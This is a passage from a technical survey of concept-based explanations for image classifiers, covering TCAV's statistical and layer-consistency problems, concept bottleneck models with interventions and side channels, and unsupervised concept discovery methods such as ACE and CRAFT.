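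If the concept examples also differ from the random ones in some other feature, the CAV can tilt toward that feature and change the TCAV score. Suppose one neuron responds to red and another to triangles, and the class "striped triangles" has the gradient (0, 1), so only the triangle neuron matters. A pure red CAV, (1, 0), gives a derivative of 0. If the red examples contain more triangles than the random ones, the CAV might tilt to (0.96, 0.28). The derivative is then 0.28 for every image, and the TCAV score for "red" is 1. Even a slight tilt can have this effect because the score counts only the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes.

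Nicolson and colleagues observed this in their second network. The class depended only on stripes and triangles, yet "red" also scored highly. They argue that the network was unlikely to be using red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because red reliably indicated a triangle in that dataset, and a network could have used it as extra evidence without making a mistake. *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts, and that probes have the same problem.

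The same problem gives the retinopathy result a second possible explanation. If images with HMA usually also show the smaller aneurysms typical of level 1, the HMA direction would include both, and its score at level 1 could be high even if the network gave HMA no weight there.

The choice of negative set can also change what a CAV means. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and built CAVs from skin images that experts had labelled for 12 clinical concepts. With random images as the negative set, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. With images labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAVs for opposite concepts were then often the most similar to each other. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with all the others. Nicolson and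 colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused this, and they conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful scores.

Irregular or atypical features had scored highly for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores had agreed across layers. An analyst who checked only for plausibility would have accepted the results.

A CAV can also encode where a concept appears. Because a convolutional layer has separate activations for each position, the CAV's numbers can be arranged as a map, where the length of the vector at each position shows how much that position contributes. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, the map was close to zero on the right. They then used such CAVs to test a network trained on the class "striped triangles on the left". The CAV for "stripes on the left" had a high score, while "stripes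 on the right" often scored no differently from random CAVs, so the network's response to stripes depended on their position. For the melanoma network, the map for "dark borders" was high mainly at the top, which suggested that the CAV represented a dark top edge better than borders in general. Randomly flipping the example images improved the classifier's accuracy but barely changed the map.

### Layers that give different answers

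Kim and colleagues compute a score for one layer at a time, and nothing guarantees that the layers agree. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations of one layer into those of a later one. CAVs v₁ and v₂ in the two layers have the same effect on the network if, for every input,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding v₁ in an earlier layer always produces the same step in a later layer only if f, the function from the earlier layer to the later one, is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. An ordinary network is very unlikely to have this form. For example, many layers replace negative numbers with zero. Raising a number from 1 to 2 before such a layer raises its output by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 changes nothing, so no fixed step in the later layer matches the step in the earlier one.

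Nicolson and colleagues searched ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs, for a direction in a later layer that matched an earlier layer's CAV for stripes. Even the best match had a clear error. The ordinary CAVs matched better than random directions did, so the layers have something in common. The researchers speculate that each layer encodes a different component of the same concept.

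The scores can therefore conflict between layers. In a network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so poor CAVs do not explain the conflict. In ResNet-50, tests at the next-to-last layer found that stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards, while tests at earlier layers found no such sensitivity.

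To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers whose score is above that of random CAVs − 0.5)|

The consistency is 0.5 if three of four layers are above the random level, and 0 if two are. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of 6 classes and 16 concepts in ResNet-50. The layers disagreed completely in only 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% in ResNet-50, but the consistency was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases.

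One recommendation is to compute CAVs at several layers, which can expose a conflict between layers but doesn't resolve it. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the picture raised the malignancy score at one layer and lowered it at another. The two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, so there was no good reason to trust either layer more.

### The example images and the significance test

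The 500 runs guard against an unlucky choice of random images, but they do not show whether a different set of striped pictures would give the same score. The concept images are also few and easy to tamper with. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, found that subtle changes to these images can hide the importance of stripes for recognising zebras, or make corgis seem important for recognising honeycombs.

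The significance test also has faults. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried it on concepts they expected to be unrelated to the class: colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". The t-test declared every one of them significant. They found that scores from meaningless CAVs do not follow a normal distribution and vary more than the t-test assumes. For example, if the images in a class have similar gradients, a meaningless CAV has a positive derivative for nearly all of them or nearly none, so its score is usually close to 1 or 0 rather than 0.5.

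Their alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the example images, trains a CAV on them, computes the score, and repeats this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. This reduced the false positives to 5% for aprons and 13% for sharks, and to zero after correction for multiple tests. Calling these results false positives relies on intuition, since nobody knew whether the network used colour to recognise aprons. But a test that finds a relation in 100% of unlikely cases is too lenient to be of much use to an analyst.

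Pfau and colleagues also replaced the tiny shift along the CAV with a full step. With a CAV of length one and p for the predicted probability of the class, their sensitivity is

s(x) = p(a(x) + 10v) − p(a(x))

A large step accounts for the possibility that the head responds differently further along the arrow. To test their measure, they trained a network on images of lymph-node tissue in which the cancerous samples had higher contrast, then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. Given pairs of images, their measure correctly identified the more sensitive one 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV's derivative, which is about the same as guessing. On pictures of clothes with added textures, the figures were 64% and 53%. This test is harder than the one Kim and colleagues used, because they designed TCAV to describe whole classes, but TCAV's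 class score is a count of these same derivatives.

### Faster and steadier scores

Hundreds of runs take time when each one trains a classifier on 100,000 numbers. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the training with a subtraction:

v = (average activations of the concept images) − (average activations of all the images)

The second average includes both concept and random images, so it lies on the line between the averages of the two groups. The arrow therefore points the same way as one drawn from the random group's average to the concept group's. In experiments that included medical concepts, *FastCAV* led to insights similar to those from the established classifier, both in TCAV and in a method that uses TCAV to score clusters of image segments. Its speed also allowed the researchers to follow CAVs through the layers of a ResNet-50 during training. *FastCAV* makes TCAV faster, but its CAVs are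 no better at isolating the concept. If the striped pictures contain more grass than the random ones, the difference between the averages points towards grass too.

Averages also vary from sample to sample. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) measures how much a CAV changes when its examples do. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, summarise the finding: the variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of images sampled. They then show that the TCAV score may not settle down in the same way. For one image, suppose the derivative varies around a true value μ with a standard deviation of σ/√N. The probability that it is positive is

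Φ(√N × μ/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If μ is a tenth of σ, the probability is 0.84 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 400, so more examples settle the sign. If μ is 0, the probability stays at 0.5 however many examples the analyst collects. The image counts as a full 1 or a full 0, and which one it is depends on chance. The problem is greatest for concepts with little influence, where an analyst most needs a reliable answer.

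Averaging several runs steadies the score, but dividing a fixed supply of examples among them has a cost. If μ is again a tenth of σ and the analyst splits 400 examples into four batches of 100, the expected score is 0.84 instead of 0.98. Schnoor and colleagues therefore train a single CAV on all the examples and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

vote(x) = Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of the derivative for that image, estimated from the variability of the CAV. A derivative far above zero gives a vote of almost 1, and one near zero gives about 0.5. Under the method's assumptions, the vote is the probability that the concept has a positive influence on the class score for that image.

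For the five zebra photographs, suppose each number in the CAV has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of each derivative is then half the length of its gradient, and the votes 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 become 0.88, 0.95, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.98. The class score falls from 0.8 to 0.76. If the four positive gradients were a thousand times shorter, the graded score would still be 0.76, because the derivatives and their standard deviations would shrink by the same factor. This version accounts for uncertainty about the sign, but like the original it does not account for the strength of the influence. A simpler version, which multiplies every derivative by the same constant α, does account for strength.

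Schnoor and colleagues tested their scores on CUB with ten attributes, ten bird species and up to 400 examples, and drew the examples 250 times in each setting. The standard TCAV score varied most in every comparison. A graded score adjusted to match the average over several runs varied least, without training several CAVs. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the main gain was a more accurate statement of certainty.

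They also compared two ways of building the reference CAV for an attribute. One used the difference between all birds with the attribute and all birds without it. The other took the difference within each species and averaged over species, to keep the CAV from partly encoding which species tend to have the attribute. The two CAVs could give considerably different shares of positive derivatives for the same species and attribute. Schnoor and colleagues conclude that a smoother score can allow for chance variation in a CAV but cannot remove the influence of other properties on its direction.

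## Models that must predict concepts first

TCAV can detect only concepts that a network formed during training, and the direction it finds may mix several properties. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) doesn't have to search for concepts, because its designers choose them in advance and train the model to predict them before the label. Koh and colleagues used this design in 2020 to bring the two steps of the 2009 attribute classifiers into deep networks.

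### The design and three ways to train it

The model computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g takes an image x and returns k numbers, one for each concept. The head f takes only these k numbers and returns the prediction ŷ. For the knee x-rays, g estimates 10 clinical concepts and f uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k neurons and train each neuron to match one concept. Only the training images need concept labels, because g supplies the values for new images.

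Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the correct answers. Let L_Y be the loss for the label and L_C the loss for a single concept. Training image i has pixels xᵢ, true concept values cᵢ and true label yᵢ, and j runs over the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- Independent training fits the two parts separately. It chooses g to minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) and f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ). The head learns from true concept values, although it will later receive predicted ones.
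- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then chooses f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ). The head learns from predicted values and can adapt to the typical mistakes of g.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

The weight λ sets how much label accuracy joint training trades for concept accuracy. Suppose one model has a label loss of 0.20 and a concept loss of 0.10, and another has 0.15 and 0.50. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.30 and 0.65, so the first model is better. With λ = 0.01 they are 0.201 and 0.155, so the second is better, even though its "bone spur" number is a much less accurate measure of bone spurs. Joint training becomes standard training, which ignores the concepts, as λ approaches 0, and sequential training as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues picked the value that gave the best label accuracy while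 keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

### Accuracy in the 2020 experiments

The x-ray grades run from 0 to 3, and Koh and colleagues used the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between the predicted and the true grade. For the birds, they measured the share of photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee x-rays (RMSE) | Birds (share wrong) |
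|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Standard model with concepts as an extra output | 0.425 | 0.162 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. Radiologists use these same concepts when they grade a knee, so the concept list fits the task unusually well. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard model.

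Koh and colleagues give a partial explanation for a simple case in which all the relations are linear. Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variances of the random noise in the concepts and in the label. With plenty of training data, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

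With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a label noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the bound is 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to about 0.5. The calculation assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, so it does not apply when the label also depends on something missing from the concept list.

On the bird photographs, the bottleneck lowered accuracy, and joint training recovered most of the loss. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier given the true values of all 112 attributes identifies every species correctly, so the bottleneck's lower accuracy must come mainly from errors in predicting the attributes from the photographs. The best model in the table predicts the concepts alongside the species instead of before it, so correcting its concepts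 does not change the predicted species.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether probes could predict the concepts from the activations of a standard model, trained without a bottleneck. The probes got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, against about 3% for the bottlenecks. For a typical attribute, "absent" is about nine times as common as "present", so a probe that always answered "absent" would be wrong about 10% of the time. The F1 score is more informative because it gives no credit for correct "absent" answers. It was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottlenecks. On the x-rays, the RMSE for the concepts was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottlenecks. The bird probes covered only one layer near the end of the network, so probes on an earlier layer might have predicted simple attributes such as colours better.

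### Correcting a concept by hand

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with another value, and the model recomputes its prediction. Suppose a model grades knees with the head

grade = 0.5 + 1.0 × spur + 0.5 × narrowing

and g returns 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.4 for a narrowed joint space. The grade is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.6. A doctor looks at the x-ray and decides that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image. She sets the spur to 0, and the grade becomes 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. The estimate for narrowing stays where it was. The difference of 0.9 is the spur's whole contribution, so she has also learned why the first grade was so high.

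The intervention changes a value in the model, not the patient's knee. Suppose, as in an example from Koh and colleagues, that swelling often accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Removing the swelling would not change the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling could still make the predicted grade more accurate, because swelling is evidence of the disease.

To simulate a doctor correcting the model, Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted x-ray concepts with the values that radiologists had recorded, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two of the 10 concepts cut the RMSE from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from one radiologist, so the researchers suggest that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone. They add that only a careful study with people could show this.

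Correcting concepts can also make a model worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. Training had put so little weight on the concepts that the predictions matched them poorly, and the head had adapted to those predictions. Koh and colleagues chose the same λ for the bird dataset, so a value that is safe for one dataset can be too small for another.

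The training scheme also mattered. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others. It was better than them when all 10 concepts had their true values, because its head had learned from true values. A single weighted sum, as in the example above, is easier to read than the usual three-layer head, but corrections helped less when it was used, even though the accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

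Correcting a bird attribute is more complicated because the heads of the sequential and joint models receive a raw score ℓ for each attribute, called a logit, rather than a probability. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts a logit of 2 into a probability of 0.88, and a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of the logits on the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also tried a head that receives probabilities, which a user can set directly to 0 or 1. It responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was higher (0.224 versus 0.199).

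Correcting concepts substantially reduced errors in classifying birds, but it took corrections to several groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours. This result is optimistic because the simulated expert, or oracle, never makes a mistake. The oracle also supplies class-level concepts, which describe the species rather than the individual bird, and all 112 values together practically identify the species. Koh and colleagues withheld the values for parts hidden in the photograph, which makes the test more realistic but does not remove the problem.

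### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

An ordinary classifier can learn to recognise a bird by its surroundings. To test whether a bottleneck reduces this risk, Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. In the training images, each species had its own kind of scene, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, they shuffled the pairings, so robins might appear on grassy plains.

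With the backgrounds shuffled, the standard model got the species wrong in 62.7% of test photographs, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. A likely reason the bottlenecks did better is that many species share an attribute such as black wings, so in training black wings appear against many backgrounds, while each species appears against only one. The bottlenecks still did worse than on ordinary photographs, where they got the species wrong 20% to 24% of the time. Shuffling the backgrounds also doubled the share of attributes they got wrong, to about 7%.

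Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every list of concepts to make a model more robust. The outcome depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. For example, if every black-winged species in the training images had appeared in a forest, a model could have learned to predict black wings whenever an image showed trees.

### When the concept list is incomplete

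Few tasks come with a concept list as complete as the 112 bird attributes. To see what happens without one, Marcou and colleagues cut the bird attributes from 112 to 22 and the attributes in Animals with Attributes 2 from 85 to 9. With the full lists, a bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts was about as accurate as a standard network (69.6% against 68.6% on birds, 92.3% against 92.9% on animals). With the short lists, it fell far behind:

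| Model | Birds, 22 attributes | Animals, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Linear classifier given the true concept values | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |

For the animals, even perfect knowledge of the nine attributes gives only 76.2% accuracy, so a model needs other information to match the standard network.

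One remedy is a side channel, a set of extra numbers z that the model computes from the image and passes to the head along with the concept values:

ŷ = f(g(x), z(x))

Nobody labels these numbers, so training can use them for anything that improves the prediction. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out the drawback. The side channel may carry information about a listed concept too, and then a user cannot change that concept alone. Suppose the knee model becomes

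grade = 0.5 + 0.2 × spur + 0.1 × narrowing + 1.0 × z

and z is 0.88 for the same x-ray. The grade is still 1.6. When the doctor sets the spur to 0, the grade falls only to 1.42, because z still reflects the apparent spur. The side channel has weakened her correction from 0.9 to 0.18.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, found this weakness in practice. Bottlenecks with extra unlabelled numbers predicted well, but correcting their concepts hardly changed their accuracy. Their alternative, the concept embedding model, puts the extra capacity inside the concepts. For each concept i, the model computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes the head a mixture:

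cᵢ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Suppose for "white wings" c⁺ is (1.0, 0.2), c⁻ is (0.1, 0.6) and p is 0.1, so the mixture is (0.19, 0.56). A birdwatcher who can see white wings sets p to 1, and the head receives (1.0, 0.2) instead. Both vectors come from the image, so they can hold details that a yes or no would lose.

During training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time. This random intervention, which they named RandInt, made the trained model respond much better to corrections. On a celebrity photograph task with only six concepts for 256 classes, the concept embedding model was about 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts. It also tolerated a few wrong corrections, but its accuracy fell when there were many. The models with extra unlabelled numbers were less affected by wrong corrections, probably for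 the same reason that correct ones helped them little.

One drawback of concept embeddings is that they can contain information users cannot see in the concept probabilities. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "white wings" were close together for birds of the same species. They took this as evidence that the vectors capture meaningful structure, but it also means that a "white wings" vector can help identify the species in ways unrelated to wings. Setting the concept's probability p to 1 selects the "present" vector, along with whatever else that vector contains.

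Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat concept embeddings as a kind of side channel and measure how much a model depends on it. They remove the side channel's dependence on the image, for example by averaging over its values for the training images, and compare the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones. The sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree.

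Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task for which the concepts were sufficient. This can happen when the head is too simple. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate the cases, so a linear head needs the side channel to supply a combination such as "the first but not the second". The model then depends on unnamed numbers even though the list of concepts is complete.

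Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two kinds of prediction. A linear model that judged whether celebrities were young scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and the penalty moved most of the model's weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. The penalised models also responded more to corrections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead uses dropout, which randomly switches off side-channel numbers during training so that the head cannot depend on them too much. In Debot and Marra's comparison, dropout raised the independence score only until accuracy began to suffer, and their penalty raised it further.

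Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still depend heavily on its side channel. Testing a model with corrections measures how much control a user has over the listed concepts, but not how much of a prediction those concepts explain.

### When corrections help

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists unpredictable interventions among the five main limitations of models trained on concept labels. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have clarified when correcting a predicted concept will improve the model's final prediction.

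The training objective seems to matter more than the presence of a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds a term to the loss that measures how well the model predicts the label after someone has corrected every concept:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(c, z(x)), y)

The head receives the true concepts c together with the side channel z. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model with this term and a side channel of 500 numbers on the birds with 22 attributes. It reached 73.31% accuracy before any correction, compared with 47.61% for an independent bottleneck, and it gained more from corrections. Corrections hardly affected the same kind of model trained without the term.

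Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training tends to find the simplest solution. If the head already has the true concepts, it is simpler to use them and keep the side channel for whatever they lack than to encode them again. The heads' weights fit this hypothesis. For a given species, the model with the added term and the independent bottleneck shared an average of 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a side-channel model without the term shared only 2.01 with the independent bottleneck.

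Marcou and colleagues also found that the term was necessary when the side channel was large. With 500 side-channel numbers and no term, corrections left accuracy on the reduced bird task almost unchanged. With the term, corrections raised accuracy strongly whether the side channel had 20 numbers or 500.

Their model also changes the side channel when a user corrects a concept. For each image, it treats the concept scores and the side-channel scores as normal variables and estimates how they vary together. For one concept score s and one side-channel score r, with means μ_s and μ_r, the corrected concept changes the expected value of r to

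μ_r + (cov(s, r) / var(s)) × (s − μ_s)

Suppose the model predicted −1 for a concept and the user corrects it to 2. If the concept's variance is 1 and its covariance with the side-channel score is 0.5, that score rises by 1.5. In the knee example, such a link could lower z when the doctor rejects the spur. Once all 22 attributes were set to their true values, the bird model was more than 90% accurate, compared with 84.9% for a linear classifier given only those values. The side channel therefore added useful information without blocking the corrections. The method depends on the model learning a strong link within each image, which Marcou and colleagues do not guarantee. The table of covariances also grows with the square of the number of variables.

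The added term L_int measures the loss only after every concept has been corrected, but a doctor may check only one or two. In a simple model, correcting only some concepts can make the prediction worse if their errors had cancelled out. Under the first knee formula, a patient with a spur (1) and no narrowing (0) has a true grade of 1.5. If the model predicts 0.6 for the spur and 0.8 for the narrowing, the errors cancel and it still gets 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.5. Correcting only the spur raises the grade to 1.9, and correcting the narrowing as well returns it to 1.5.

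Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often this kind of harm occurs. They trained side-channel models on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders. They counted a correction path as harmful if the average loss at any point along it was higher than before the first correction. Training with L_int made the models better on average with all attributes corrected than with none, but 91.2% of the paths were still harmful.

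To reduce this, Verghese and colleagues added a second term that penalises the model during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

With both terms, the share of harmful paths fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst harm on a path fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections was 78.11%, compared with 78.21% with L_int alone. The 91.2% measures how common the harms were, and their average size was small even before the second term was added. The random orders are also a limitation, since a doctor would choose which concepts to check. In the bird tests and in artificial data, harm was more common when the listed concepts explained less of the label.

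Verghese and colleagues also prove that corrections can do arbitrarily great harm even when a model keeps almost all the missing information in its side channel and keeps each concept's information in the number that users change. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed these two conditions for side channels that leave corrections effective, but had noted that they could not guarantee good corrections by themselves, because the outcome also depends on the head. Correcting the concept while z stays fixed can give the head a combination of values that it handles wrongly.

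A bottleneck without a side channel can have the same problem if its concept scores contain leakage, which is extra information about the label that the head has learned to use. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that standard bottlenecks may make more errors after several corrections and attributes this to leakage. Variants that limit leakage gained more from corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that when training limits leakage, accuracy rises steadily with each corrected group of bird attributes.

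The quality of corrections is likely to matter more as a concept bottleneck improves. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that kept the evidence for each concept in the right place gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares sources of corrections on an artificial robot-classification task. A concept bottleneck was 83.9% accurate without help. After at most one correction per robot, it reached 95.2% with perfect corrections, 89.8% with an expert's and 84.7% with a large language model's. Even when the expert corrected every concept, accuracy reached only 90.6%, so the 2020 oracle gives an upper limit on what a human partner could add.

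The same benchmark includes a probabilistic bottleneck that gave every robot the same label, and correcting its concepts rarely changed that label. When someone corrects a concept, this model replaces it with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and training had made the two vectors nearly identical. Espinosa Zarlenga had found that models of this type responded to corrections on the bird dataset, so a design that responds on one dataset may not respond on another.

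All these tests also assume that someone corrects the concepts the model got wrong. People do this to some extent. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that participants changed a concept value were about five times higher when the model had detected the concepts wrongly than when it had detected them correctly.

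## Finding concepts in images without labels

TCAV and concept bottleneck models both need people to choose the concepts and supply examples or labels for each one. Labelling every CUB photograph for 112 attributes takes about 1.3 million judgements. Choosing the concepts is harder than labelling them. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that the list of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may test the wrong ones. Using concept discovery, which needs no concept labels, they found that the most important concept for a network's basketball class was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. Someone choosing concepts by hand would probably have tested balls, hoops and courts.

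### ACE step by step

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, explains one class at a time. They applied it to 100 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, using the Inception V3 network:

1. Take 50 photographs of the class and cut each one into segments, which are groups of neighbouring, similar pixels. Do this at three scales, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph. Large segments tend to show objects, and small ones parts or textures. This gives 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 in all.
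2. Resize each segment to the size that the network accepts, with grey filling the area around it.
3. Run every segment through the network and record its activations at one late layer. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a layer that matches both textures and objects reasonably well.
4. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats.
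5. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre and drop the rest as outliers. Then drop whole clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs. A single picture with a lot of grass can produce a grass cluster that has little to do with the class.
6. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with its segments as the concept examples.

At most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain after step 5, so ACE discards at least 86% of them. It does not measure how much of the information used for the prediction was in the discarded segments.

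The remaining clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the image that did not belong from sets of six, and were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. In another test, participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and they chose the concept 95.6% of the time. When they described it in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. People therefore agreed more often on which segments belonged together than on what the segments showed.

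Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. It classified pieces of zebra skin as "zebra" even with no animal in the picture.

### What cutting and resizing do to the input

ACE resizes segments without preserving their proportions. If a zebra's leg fills a rectangle 20 pixels wide and 60 pixels high, stretching it to 300 × 300 pixels makes it 15 times as wide but only 5 times as high, so the leg ends up as broad as a flank. Resizing also removes information about scale. This can help, as when ACE put two car windows in the same cluster although one was twice as large as the other, but it could also lead ACE to group pebbles with boulders.

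The grey filling affects the activations too. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, warns that many filling colours are not neutral for a network. Two segments might therefore end up in the same cluster partly because their grey surroundings have similar outlines.

Later methods avoid some of these problems. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, which runs whole photographs through the network and divides up the activations instead of the pixels. A late convolutional layer might have 7 × 7 positions, and ICE treats the list of channel values at each position as one item. ICE needs no filling or stretching, but its regions follow a coarse grid rather than the outlines of things. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues,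 2022) uses square crops enlarged to full size. Modern networks are often trained on such crops, so these inputs resemble their training data, but one crop may contain several things.

Grobrügge and colleagues return to irregular segments in HU-MCD, their 2025 method. They cut the photographs with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts. They then pass the photograph and the outline through the classifier, and from the second layer on they ignore values that come only from outside the outline. The first layer still receives the whole photograph, so a narrow band around each segment affects the result. They accept this because stricter masking could erase the shape of a small, precisely cut object such as a tyre. SAM learned from outlines that people had drawn, so HU-MCD's concepts reflect both what people regard as separate things and what the classifier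 distinguishes.

### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

ACE, ICE and CRAFT look quite different, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that their central step solves the same problem. Call any piece of an image with its own activations a patch, whether it is a segment, a crop or one position in a layer. The method looks for k directions v₁ to vₖ, the dictionary, and for k scores per patch, so that the activations aᵢ of patch i are approximately a weighted sum of the directions:

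aᵢ ≈ uᵢ₁v₁ + uᵢ₂v₂ + … + uᵢₖvₖ

It chooses the directions and the scores to minimise the total squared error over all patches:

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − Σⱼ uᵢⱼvⱼ‖²

Kůr and colleagues describe the result as an encoder, which turns activations into concept scores, and a decoder, which turns the scores back into activations. The network's head can then process the rebuilt activations in place of the originals. If the head is not too sensitive to small changes, a small rebuilding error changes the prediction only slightly.

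The methods differ mainly in the constraints they place on the scores and directions:

| Method | Constraint on the scores | Constraint on the directions |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | One score is 1 and the others are 0 | None |
| Principal component analysis, PCA | None | At right angles to one another |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation, NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative scores | No negative numbers |
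| Subspaces (MCD, HU-MCD) | None | In groups, with each group forming one concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes them, and only a few are above zero | None in the standard version |

Suppose a layer has one neuron for mouths and one for eyes, and three patches of a dog's face have the activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). The last patch shows both parts. Each method looks for two directions:

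- k-means must put two of the patches in one cluster. It can put the patch with both parts with the mouth, which gives a centre of (4, 2) and a total squared error of 8. Nothing in the result shows that the patch contains two things.
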